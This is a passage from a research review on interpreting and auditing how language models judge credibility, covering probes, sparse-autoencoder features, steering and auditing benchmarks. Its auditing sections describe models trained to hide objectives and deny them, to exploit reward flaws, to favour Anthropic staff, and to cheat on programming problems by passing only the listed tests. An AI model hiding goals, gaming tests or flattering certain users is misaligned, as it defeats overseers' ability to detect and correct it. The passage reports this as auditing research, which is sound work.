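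Another probe, trained to tell valid statistics from impossible ones, had an AUC on new scenarios of only 0.52 in Qwen and 0.56 in OLMo. A nonlinear probe did no better, and the linear probe did not exceed 0.60 at any layer. This fits the models' failure to discount invalid numbers, which would be hard to do without a general signal that the numbers are invalid.

But a model may still hold the information when a probe fails to transfer. The scenarios involve different errors, and a model might not represent a narrow interval and a high correlation along the same direction. In OLMo, a probe trained and tested on the retention scenario had an AUC of 0.995 even within the thread. It may have relied on the unusual digits in the impossible interval, or on a signal specific to that kind of error.

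Pradhan and Goley's results from single claims suggest that the models don't have one direction for numerical validity. A probe trained on public health had an AUC of 0.00 on retention, meaning it ranked every pair the wrong way round. The researchers count this as perfect separation, because a reversed probe would be right every time. By that measure, average separation in Qwen was 0.87 for single claims and 0.52 for claims in a thread. The drop shows that a signal weakens when the model has several sources to combine, but not that the signal was ever a single direction.

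### Large MLP effects and a few late heads

To test which words affect the answer, Pradhan and Goley used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the words describing the analyst's method and statistics, then restored the original internal states one layer and one group of positions at a time. In Qwen, restoring the states at those words had the most effect in the earlier layers, and restoring the state at the last position had the most effect in the later ones. The change came at layers 46 to 52, which are 72 to 81 per cent of the way through the model. Liao and Cao's layers 19 to 21 are at a similar relative depth, 68 to 75 per cent, although the task was rather different. The effect of restoration at each layer was almost identical for valid and impossible statistics.

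The analyst's words mattered much less when other sources agreed with the analyst. A weighted sum with fixed weights does not fit this result well, because the same description of a method has a large weight in one thread and almost none in another. Pradhan and Goley point out that their influence score becomes less sensitive as more sources agree, so part of the change in behaviour may come from the measurement. But the tracing results changed in the same way. Whether cues simply add up evidently depends on the cues, since in Liao and Cao's experiment good sourcing added the same amount under every type of masthead.

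Pradhan and Goley also used direct logit attribution to measure how strongly each component of Qwen pushed the answer towards the analyst's number. MLP layers contributed 4 to 8 times as much as attention heads. A search limited to attention heads, like the one that produced the circuit for Mary and John, would therefore miss most of the direct effect.

Yet in all three scenarios, the same small set of heads in the late layers drove one part of the process, reducing the influence of an analyst who used unsuitable jargon. Pradhan and Goley suggest that these heads form a localised circuit. This is compatible with the MLP layers' larger overall contribution if that contribution is spread across many layers, while the attention contribution comes from a few heads. The heads may also supply information that the MLP layers then amplify. An MLP layer works on one position at a time, so it can respond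 to the analyst's method at the last position only after attention has moved that information there.

Direct logit attribution can't settle this question because it measures only direct effects, which favours late components, since they have few later components to act through. Pradhan and Goley acknowledge that indirect pathways could partly compensate for the effects they measured. The natural next step would be to ablate the late heads and check whether Qwen then rates the jargon as credible.

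### Trustworthiness in individual heads

In *Do You Trust Me?*, Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026) provide the most direct evidence about attention heads. They studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,400 personal accounts of buying something, each rated by readers for trustworthiness. For each head, they compared the average size of its output at the last token for accounts with high and low ratings.

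In Llama, heads that responded differently to the two groups appeared from the early layers to the late ones. In Mistral they were mostly in the middle and late layers, and in Qwen they were concentrated in the final layers. This variation would be surprising if models generally used a compact credibility circuit at a fixed depth.

Individual heads contained little information about the ratings. Yeo and colleagues trained a probe on each head. The best probe in each model classified 66.5 per cent of accounts correctly in Llama, 66.9 per cent in Mistral and 61.8 per cent in Qwen. These figures overstate how informative the heads are, because each is the best of many. Llama and Mistral each have 1,024 heads, and the test set had 280 accounts. If 1,024 classifiers chose at random between two groups of equal size, the best would be right about 60 per cent of the time. The results for Llama and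 Mistral are clearly above that level, but the result for Qwen, which has 784 heads, is barely above it.

The location of the best head is also uncertain. In Qwen it was in layer 25 with a linear probe and layer 2 with a nonlinear one. Probes on the residual stream were more consistent, with the highest accuracy at around layers 18 to 24 in all three models. We would expect this if many heads each add a little information to a shared signal that becomes clearest in the middle and late layers.

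However, the experiment doesn't show that the models use this signal. Yeo and colleagues did no patching or ablation, and their labels were the readers' ratings rather than the models' own answers. When asked to answer "high" or "low", the models matched the readers only 56 to 65 per cent of the time. A head could therefore predict the readers' ratings without affecting the model's answer.

### Which predictions survive

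The weak-cue view is right that cues can add up, as the outlet and the sourcing do in Liao and Cao's experiment. But the outlet's name is not a weak cue. It can move the score by more than 10 logits, and it outweighs the article's content in five of seven models. The view's assumption that cues have fixed weights also fails, at least where a source's influence depends on whether other sources agree. Its claim that many components are involved has more support. Yeo and colleagues' weak single-head probes and Liao and Cao's inconclusive feature search both fit that claim, although neither is a causal test.

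The experiments support a weaker form of the single-direction view. The outlet and the content affect the last token at the same layers and at the same pace, and methodological style has a direction that applies across subjects. This is good evidence of a shared stage in the model's computation. Nobody has yet shown that outlet and content share a direction at that stage, and numerical validity seems to contribute little to the stage unless the model is prompted to check the numbers.

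The explanation based on data and tools correctly predicts that tidier prompts help. Using matched pages, Liao and Cao traced where the judgement arrives to a few layers, much as researchers have done for algorithmic tasks. A fair comparison would also require patching heads and MLP layers one at a time, and in groups to allow for backup components, which they did not do. Researchers could use the same matched pages to do this, counting the effective number of contributors for a change of outlet and for a change of content and checking how far the two lists overlap. They could then do the same for indirect object identification in the same model.

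## What this means for auditing a model's judgements

Suppose a news aggregator uses a language model to rate the credibility of articles and decide which to recommend. Its editors would accept a higher rating for an article because it names its sources, but not a lower rating because the author has a foreign-sounding name. Auditors check whether the model bases its ratings on acceptable evidence or on cues it should ignore.

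An audit of a model's judgement may involve detection, attribution or certification, and each requires different evidence. Detection establishes that the model is forming a particular judgement, such as that a request is harmful. Attribution finds the cues that drive the judgement. Certification establishes that a particular cue, such as the author's name, plays no part in it. When many small contributors produce a judgement, certification is affected most, because it has to account for all of them, and detection is affected least, because it needs only their total.

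The ladder of causal evidence that Joshi and colleagues describe applies to audits too. If changing a layer's activations changes how often a model refuses requests, those activations affect refusal on the prompts tested, though perhaps not on new ones. It is harder to establish what the model would have done on one particular prompt if its activations had been different. Auditors also ask about particular cases, such as whether the model would have trusted an article under another author's name, and they can often find out by changing the name and running the model again.

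### Reading 20 features out of 200

In the earlier example, 200 features in a model each contribute 0.02 to a credibility score of 4.0. An auditor ranks the features by contribution and reads the descriptions of the top 20. Together, these 20 features contribute 0.4, or 10 per cent of the score.

Suppose that 15 of the 200 features respond to the author's name and together contribute 0.30. Because all the features are equally strong, small measurement errors determine which ones reach the top 20. On average, 1.5 name features (20 × 15/200) will make the list, and there is a 19 per cent chance that none will. The auditor will typically see one or two, which are easy to dismiss because each supplies half a per cent of the score. If the model had used a single name feature worth 0.30 instead, that feature would have been at the top of the list.

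The auditor also has to recognise a name feature from its description, which can be wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that picked out places in Italy almost perfectly, although its machine-written description mentioned the names of researchers and scientific authors. If the auditor recognises each name feature on the list only half the time, the chance of missing all of them rises to 46 per cent.

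The power of this search, meaning its chance of finding the forbidden cue if the model uses it, is therefore 54 per cent. Suppose the auditor initially thought it equally likely that the model did or didn't use authors' names. If the search never raises a false alarm, then after a clean result

P(model uses names) = (0.5 × 0.457) / (0.5 × 0.457 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.31

A clean result has lowered the probability only from 50 to 31 per cent. With a power of 95 per cent, the same result would have lowered it to about 5 per cent, but the auditor would have needed to read about 70 features. "No suspicious feature found" is therefore weak evidence unless the auditor also states how likely the search was to find one if it existed.

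The missed cue could still matter. A difference of 0.30 is unimportant for an article with a score of 4.0, but it can reverse the verdict on an article whose score is close to zero. A model that judges thousands of articles will score many of them close to zero.

Auditors can't calculate a search's power this precisely for a real model, because they don't know which features it uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that without a list of the true features, it is difficult to tell whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has recovered anything meaningful. Auditors can instead estimate the power by planting a known cue or behaviour in a model and counting how often the search finds it.

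### Probes and features as detectors

A signal spread over many features is much less of a problem for a linear probe, because the probe can add them up. Suppose credible articles raise each of the 200 features by half a standard deviation, and the features otherwise vary independently. A single feature would separate credible articles from dubious ones with an AUC of only 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. A probe that weighted all 200 features equally would have an AUC above 0.999. Even if only 15 features carried the signal, a probe that learned to use just those 15 would have an AUC of 0.91.

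In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found much the same pattern with a real judgement, whether a user's request has harmful intent. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts to a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other sources. These included new jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a model's refusals, and harmless requests about harmful text, such as a request to repeat it in capital letters.

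The linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the new prompts. No single SAE feature could fit even the training prompts well. Combinations of about 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Smith and colleagues had expected the features to do better, because they thought a few meaningful features would be less likely than a probe to pick up accidental differences between datasets.

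They suggest several explanations. Gemma may not represent harmful intent as a basic concept, in which case the probe combines many other concepts. Or Gemma may represent it, but the SAE failed to learn it. The SAE did lose some information, since probes trained on its reconstruction of the activations lost 0.04 to 0.05 of AUC on the new prompts. But this loss is small, so the judgement may still be a mixture of concepts.

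Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches on 113 datasets, which covered film reviews, fake news, hate speech and many simpler properties. For each dataset, they tried five ordinary methods and kept whichever did best on validation data. When they added probes built from SAE features to the options, they kept an SAE probe on 14 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. The SAE probes also gave no overall advantage when training examples were few, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong.

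Most of these tests used only the last token, which may not contain all the information about a judgement. On the hate speech data, a probe that could use every token had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.72 for a probe on the last token. SAE features also did better when pooled across tokens, and beat last-token probes on 19.6 per cent of 60 datasets. But this fell to 8.7 per cent when the ordinary probes could use every token too.

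Auditors can't tell from a detector's score what it has detected. For fake news, the probe had an AUC of 1.000 and the best single feature had 0.968. That feature's description mentions conspiracy theories and secretive organisations, so it may detect a topic common in this collection of fake articles, and it might be just as active on an article that debunks a conspiracy theory. In another dataset, a feature that responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation separated AI-written text from human text with an AUC of 0.82. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts in a space.

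SAE features helped researchers find misleading cues in their data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of their best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so the researchers corrected the data before training the final probes. The features therefore contributed to the probes' excellent result. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults without an SAE by checking which tokens an ordinary probe responded to most strongly.

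Neither kind of detector can show that a cue plays no part in a judgement. A probe for authors' names, like the probe that learned outlets' names, would nearly always succeed, whether or not the model used the names. A feature may also respond to only some forms of a cue. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for living rooms whose AUC was 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 when they translated the text into French. An auditor who used a feature like this to look for authors' nationalities might miss most of the ways an article can reveal them.

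### Searches for planted behaviours

Blind auditing exercises test whether investigators can discover a behaviour without knowing what it is. In an exercise by Marks and colleagues in 2025, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward. Such exercises are hard to repeat because people who have learned the answer can't take part again. A single success rate also doesn't show how much looking inside the model helped the auditors.

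Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent in *AuditBench*. They trained each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess to it. The agent questioned each version, sometimes with an additional tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a run as successful if another model judged any of the ten correct. The table gives success rates for some of the tools.

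| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| The model continues raw text, for many generated prompts | 58.0 |
| The model writes the user's next message, for many generated prompts | 53.2 |
| The auditor writes the start of the model's reply, for many generated prompts | 51.6 |
| Transcripts from an automated testing program | 30.9 |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3 |

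Only honesty steering uses the model's internals, and it was the least successful of these. Steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, so the agent pursued false leads.

Whether the internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the models. The easiest models to audit had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. On these models, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

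One hidden behaviour closely resembles a biased judgement. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this. But when the agent had the model write the user's messages, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies, and it found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

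SAE features did help with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent succeeded in only one of 16 runs by conversation alone, but in eight with the SAE, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of governments. However, two of the tools that use only the model's outputs led to success in 15 runs.

Even when a feature is relevant, an investigator may not know how to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the listed tests. The SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigating agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. An auditor who sees a feature for authors' names could similarly fail to ask whether names affect the model's verdict.

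### Why planted behaviours may mislead

These success rates may not apply to judgements a model learns in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training on one behaviour tends to change a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. A prejudice learned from millions of documents may be spread more widely, which would make it harder to find with internal tools than the behaviours in the benchmark.

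Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in ways that affect the audit. *How to train your model organism*, by Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), re-examines models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as one for when to recommend buying a car. Their average score on a conversation test was 86 per cent of the original model's, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's.

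Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained 80 of these models by another method, which recovered much of the lost quality. They then tried again to discover the rules, using nine tools. One was the logit lens, which passes a middle layer's activations through the model's final matrix to see which tokens score highest. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general knowledge and conversation had improved most. In a separate set of 19 models, its success correlated with scores on a general knowledge test (0.76). So when an internal tool fails on a planted behaviour, damage to the model may be part of the cause.

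They also built models that are closer to the problem of biased judgement. These models answer medical questions but are more likely to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis if the patient is a woman, to choose aggressive treatment if the patient is young, or to choose a low dose if the patient is Asian. The researchers confirmed each bias with pairs of case descriptions that differed only in the relevant characteristic. An auditing agent's success in finding the biases again varied with how well a model had kept its normal abilities.

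### Predicting which cues matter

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used no planted behaviours. An AI investigator looked for unexpected responses to ordinary user prompts, then edited the prompts to find what had caused them. In one case, a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the investigator changed the phrase to "I love being accepted", the story remained a comedy.

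The researchers then tested whether tools that read the model's activations would help another AI predict the results of such edits. This predictor saw the original exchange and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. It could consult either an SAE or one of two models trained to describe activations in words or answer questions about them. An edit counted as effective if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was at most 15 points.

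None of the tools improved the predictions for either Gemma or Qwen target models, with any of the three predictor families, even after considerable effort to improve how the predictors used the tools. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cue and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. One of the tools that describe activations in words explicitly identified the cue as the cause of the behaviour for only 0.6 per cent of the effective edits.

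This is the most direct evidence available on attribution, and it is discouraging for tools that only read activations. An article's activations contain information about its author, sources and tone, but an auditor can't tell from a list of these which ones determined the verdict. The effective edits also involved strong cues, so we should expect the same tools to do no better when each cue has a small effect.

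But Karvonen and colleagues excluded activation patching and steering, because a predictor using them could nearly run the experiment it was supposed to predict. So their result isn't evidence against methods that change a model's internal states.

### Changing one cue at a time

An audit may not need to locate anything inside the model. If auditors want to know whether authors' names affect credibility verdicts, they can change the names, leave everything else the same and compare the scores. Liao and Cao swapped mastheads and found that an outlet's name influenced the model's judgements, without needing to know which parts of the model were responsible.

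A swap measures the total effect of a cue, however many features carry it. In the example with 200 features, removing the author's influence would change the score by 0.30 whether that influence came from 15 features or one. If the 15 features vary independently, the earlier formula for statistical power gives a sample of about 53 matched pairs of articles. An auditor who read features instead would need to examine about 70 of them to have a good chance of recognising a relevant one.

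Swapping can also let auditors certify that a detail rarely changes a model's verdict. Suppose they change the author's name on 300 randomly chosen articles and the verdict never changes. They can then be 95 per cent confident that the name would reverse fewer than about 1 per cent of verdicts on articles of the same kind, because a rate of 1 per cent would produce no reversals in 300 trials only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). This doesn't prove that the name has no effect. An aggregator that assesses a million articles could still have up to about 10,000 reversed verdicts. Comparing the logit differences as well would reveal effects too small to reverse any of the 300 verdicts.

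The method is cheap enough to automate. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a complete investigation, with 5 to 15 edited prompts, costs about one or two dollars. Their investigator chose its edits in response to a behaviour it had already noticed, so the method is better suited to auditing a strange verdict than to searching for unsuspected bias.

### Cues nobody thought to vary

Auditors can change only the cues they think of. An audit that changes only authors' names and outlets will not reveal that a model rates articles with short paragraphs as less credible.

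Language models can help by proposing cues to test. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) presents an automated method for finding influences that a model leaves out of its written reasoning. One model suggests cues that might affect a decision, a program varies them in the inputs, and statistical tests identify those with an effect. Across seven models and three kinds of decision, the method found the gender and race biases in hiring that earlier researchers had found by hand. It also found effects of Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formal writing, which the manual studies hadn't covered. But it can only test cues that the proposing model can put into words and that the program can change in a text.

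Auditors can miss a cue even when they vary it, if it matters only in combination with others. The model that favoured Anthropic researchers would pass a test that changed a user's employer from one bank to another. Auditors can also miss a cue when others can take its place. If they remove an outlet's name but leave its web address and house style, the model may still recognise the outlet and give the same verdict. They would then wrongly conclude that reputation doesn't matter, much as an ablation can make an attention head seem unimportant when a backup head takes over. To test whether reputation matters, they would have to remove all of these cues together.

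A swap can also change more than the auditors intended. Changing an author's name may alter the author's apparent gender, nationality and fame at once. Karvonen and colleagues used a filter to remove edits that changed several things together. Auditors can also use many names for each group and check whether the effect is consistent.

Internal tools may be most useful for suggesting what to vary. An auditor who finds a feature for question marks or AI governance can use a swap to test whether it matters. Gaps in the feature dictionary are less dangerous here, because the auditor doesn't treat a missing feature as a sign that nothing is wrong.

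Developers often publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it. If the card claims that the model ignores some characteristic of an author or applicant, readers need to know which versions of the cue to that characteristic the developer varied, on what texts, and in combination with what else. They also need to know the smallest effect the test could have detected. If the claim rests on features or probes, the developer should report how often the same search found deliberately planted biases of similar size.

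## What this means for steering a model's judgements

An audit might find that a model gives too much weight to an outlet's name when it judges an article. Steering is one way to change the judgement without retraining the model. A researcher picks a direction in activation space and adds a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model runs:

steered vector = original vector + α × d

Here d is the direction, scaled to length 1, and α sets how far the vector moves. A positive α might move it towards "credible" and a negative one towards "not credible". Researchers usually make this change at a single layer, often at every token position. The model's weights stay the same, but all later layers work from the altered vector.

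The same α can be a large push in one model and a negligible one in another. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found that the residual stream vector had a length of about 10 in a Llama model, 40 in a Qwen model and 40,000 in a Gemma model at the layers they steered. They therefore set the size of each push as a fraction of the vector's length.

### Moving the total without changing the weights

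Steering can shift a judgement even when many features each contribute a little to it. In the earlier example, 200 features each add 0.02 to a credibility score. If all 200 write along one direction, subtracting enough of that direction removes their combined contribution of 4.0 in one step, and the researcher doesn't need to know which features they are.

But steering changes only the total score, so it can't correct the weight of a single cue. For example, a model might add 3 to an article's score for a reputable outlet and subtract 3 for a tabloid, then add 1.6 for good sourcing or subtract 1.6 for poor sourcing. The table compares lowering every score by 2, as steering would, with halving the outlet's weight.

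| Article | Original score | Every score lowered by 2 | Outlet's weight halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputable outlet, good sourcing | 4.6 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Reputable outlet, poor sourcing | 1.4 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Tabloid, good sourcing | −1.4 | −3.4 | 0.1 |
| Tabloid, poor sourcing | −4.6 | −6.6 | −3.1 |

Steering makes the model reject the poorly sourced article in the reputable outlet. The model still scores that article higher than the well-sourced one in the tabloid, because the outlet still makes a difference of 6 points and the sourcing 3.2. The rejection may look like a correction, but only the change to the outlet's weight reverses the order of the two articles.

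### Steering the credibility of news outlets

Liao and Cao steered the vision-language model whose credibility judgements they had traced to layers 19 to 21. They took the direction of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature for tabloids at layer 20 and added it to the model's activations for pages from the four reputable outlets. Before steering, poorly sourced articles scored +1.58 under a reputable masthead and −4.21 under a tabloid one, a gap of 5.79. Steering lowered the reputable score to −0.76 and the gap to 3.44, a reduction of 41 per cent. Stronger steering reduced it to 0.23, a gap that was not statistically significant.

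Liao and Cao steered only the reputable pages, so the tabloid scores could not have changed, and the fact that they stayed the same does not show that the intervention is selective, as Liao and Cao call it. An operator with no access to the model's internals could get much the same result by subtracting about 2.3 from the final score of every article in a reputable outlet. Either way, the operator has to know in advance which outlets' scores to lower.

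The model kept only 75 per cent of its sensitivity to content, whereas a pure shift would have left the effect of sourcing unchanged. The later layers evidently did more than pass the push on to the output. If the 75 per cent refers to the 3.29 points that good sourcing originally added in reputable outlets, the well-sourced articles fell by about 3.2 points, from +4.87 to about +1.7, while the poorly sourced ones fell by 2.3.

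The direction also worked on outlets that Liao and Cao hadn't used to find it. On pages from NPR, the Associated Press, Al Jazeera and PBS NewsHour, each unit of α lowered the score by 0.039, which they report as 61 per cent of the 0.063 drop for the original outlets. This is good evidence that the direction represents something more general than the names of the eight original outlets.

If the slopes are constant, a push that lowers the original outlets' scores by 2.35 would lower the new outlets' scores by about 1.5. That is 16 per cent of the new outlets' gap, which was larger, at 9.33, because Breitbart and InfoWars scored far below the original tabloids. The 61 per cent figure is therefore not the share of that gap closed by steering.

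It also isn't obvious that a model should ignore reputation. The model's scores for the original eight outlets have a rank correlation of 0.88 with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, so the reputations it has learned are mostly informative. The largest error is for the Daily Mail, which the model scores as mildly credible and the raters don't. Liao and Cao acknowledge that their direction reduces the influence of reputation as a whole and can't adjust it for a single outlet.

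### A one-sentence instruction

Liao and Cao also tried telling the model to weigh only the evidence in the article and ignore which outlet published it. The table compares this instruction with steering.

| Measure | No intervention | Steering | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between reputable outlets and tabloids, poor sourcing | 5.79 | 3.44 | 0.65 |
| Score in reputable outlets, poor sourcing | +1.58 | −0.76 | −6.67 |
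| Effect of good sourcing in reputable outlets | 3.29 | about 2.5 | 8.02 |

The instruction cut the gap by 89 per cent and more than doubled the effect of sourcing, so it changed the relative weights of the two cues. Steering the model along the direction that represents their combined total can't do that.

The instruction may also have led the model to check for citations instead of judging credibility in general, since the score of −6.67 is close to the −7.27 that the same kind of article received on Liao and Cao's separate question about cited sources. An operator who wants better ratings should still try an instruction first, but should test it on good articles as well as bad ones, because Pradhan and Goley's prompts made models more sceptical of valid statistics too.

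Steering is more useful as an experiment. When Liao and Cao changed the vector along one direction, the score moved, so later layers must use something that the direction affects. Researchers can also vary the size of the change continuously, and steering works even if the model is bad at following instructions. Nobody knows whether the instruction acts through the same direction, but researchers could find out by measuring the vector's position along that direction with and without the instruction.

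### Where a model stores a fact and where to edit it

Liao and Cao steered at a layer where they had located the judgement, which seems the natural place to do it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the same assumption for editing facts. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly, such as which city or country something is in.

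For each fact, they first added noise to the subject of the sentence and used causal tracing to see which MLP layers restored the probability of the right answer. They then used ROME, which rewrites the weights of one MLP layer, to make the model give a chosen false answer. They repeated the edit at nine different layers.

Edits did not work better at layers with stronger tracing effects, which suggests that finding a fact does little to help with changing it. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

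The increase was so small partly because ROME nearly always worked. Except at the last layer, its edits achieved on average more than 96 per cent of the largest possible rise in the false answer's probability, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these experiments, the layer edited explained only 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

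They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. They don't dismiss causal tracing. It was a poor guide to which layer to edit, but it helped show that the last token of the subject matters, and ROME does work better when it targets that token.

The result doesn't transfer directly to steering, because ROME changes weights rather than activations and a fact is simpler than a judgement, but the argument about overriding still applies. If the credibility score lies along a direction that persists to the output, pushing the activations along it at layer 25 could work as well as doing so at layer 20. At the end of the model, adding the difference between the final matrix's columns for "Yes" and "No" to the activations would raise the score regardless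 of where the judgement had formed. Successful steering at layer 20 is therefore weak evidence that the judgement forms there.

### Directions for reading and directions for steering

Researchers also have to choose a direction for steering, and many take it from a probe. Steering along a probe's direction can change more than the intended judgement. Suppose one number in the residual stream contains an article's credibility plus some variation caused by its topic, while a second number contains only the topic variation. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first to cancel out the topic. Steering along this direction would raise the first number and lower the second, so it would also change what the model represents about the topic. The average difference between credible and dubious articles involves only the first number, so it is a better direction for steering.

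Sadeghi and Becker measured how much this matters in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They calculated a series of directions with the formula

direction ∝ (C + λI)⁻¹ × (average of positive examples − average of negative examples)

where C describes how activations vary among examples with the same label, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the formula corrects for this variation, as the probe in the example does. As λ grows, the correction fades, leaving only the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker express λ as a multiple of τ, the average variance per dimension.

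A direction could appear to steer well only because it disrupts the model more. To prevent this, Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at the same level of side effect, which they measured as the change in the model's next-token probabilities on 200 neutral sentences.

For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes were near λ = τ in every model, with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98. The mean difference was a worse probe, with an AUC of 0.60 to 0.89, but the best steering directions, at λ = 10τ to 316τ, were much closer to it. For truthfulness, the direction at τ had 21 to 64 per cent of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two had 27 to 56 per cent more effect.

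The sentiment result depended partly on the texts. The probe used the first 120 words of each Yelp review, while the steering prompt used the first 24 words followed by "Overall, the experience was". When Sadeghi and Becker used the short prompt for both, the advantage of the intermediate direction disappeared in two of the three models. The direction at τ had 22 to 54 per cent of the mean difference's effect, down from 76 to 100 per cent. The best steering direction was still closer to the mean difference than the best probe was, in every model and for both concepts. In a separate test at ten depths in each model, this was true in 59 of 60 cases.

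In another experiment, they steered the models towards "unknown" while the models answered factual questions. Abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points among unstable wrong answers, which the model repeated in at most two of five further attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points among wrong answers it repeated at least four times. Steering credibility would presumably work similarly, reversing verdicts on borderline articles but leaving most confident misjudgements in place.

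### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Instructing a model also works better than steering it in tasks other than judging credibility. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used 500 concepts to compare ways of making two Gemma models include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while answering ordinary requests. Another language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the request and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

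Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in text. The table shows averages across the models and layers for some of the methods.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for detection and steering together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
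| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen by how well it detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best detectors and the worst steering methods, which agrees with Sadeghi and Becker's results. Choosing SAE features that were better at detection did not improve steering either. For every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following the request. Prompting's score rose from about 0.71 in the smaller model to about 1.07 in the larger one, while most steering methods improved little or not at all.

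Wu and colleagues' benchmark measures whether a concept appears in a response, not whether the model's judgements change. A model that mentioned credibility in every answer could score well and still rate articles as before. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about steering topics than about steering judgements, though Liao and Cao's comparison also favours prompting.

### Choosing features that steer

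Part of the SAEs' poor performance comes from the choice of features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which respond to particular words, from output features, which make the model produce particular words. In one example, a feature in an early layer responds to "primary". Strengthening it moderately did not steer the text towards that word, and strengthening it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Strengthening a feature for hair in a later layer produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

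To find output features, Arad and colleagues strengthen each feature while the model reads "In my experience," and check whether the words associated with the feature become more probable. In the larger Gemma model, keeping only features that did well on this test raised the *AxBench* steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe is relative to Wu and colleagues' scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Some of that improvement must come from other differences in procedure, since Arad and colleagues' scores were already higher than Wu and colleagues' without the test.

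The test may not suit judgements, because a feature that helps a model decide whether an article is credible need not promote any particular word. Arad and colleagues found that features in the middle layers tend to be neither input nor output features, and features for judgements could be among them. A feature that promotes the word "credibility" would also pass the test even if it only made the model write about credibility, without changing how it judges articles.

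Better labels also help. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched SAE features with the tags people had given posts on the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange. Steering with these features came close to LoRA's score on the benchmark but remained below prompting. Prompting also improved with the new labels, so some of the gain may come from their simpler concepts, such as "baseball". Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering a form of "controlled damage" and consider it useful for research but less so for products.

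Steering with a single feature may be the wrong approach for a judgement spread over many features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features with the strongest statistical link to a behaviour are not the best set for steering it. Other features that point in nearly the same direction as a probe for the behaviour tend to steer about as well. Including them could recover some of what is lost when a dictionary splits one concept into several narrow features.

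### Broad traits and general ability

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues steered broader traits, including sycophancy, malice and a tendency to invent facts. They used one set of instructions to encourage a trait and another to discourage it, then took the difference between the model's mean activations for responses with the trait and responses without it. This gave them a direction they could use to strengthen or weaken the trait without having to find the components that produce it.

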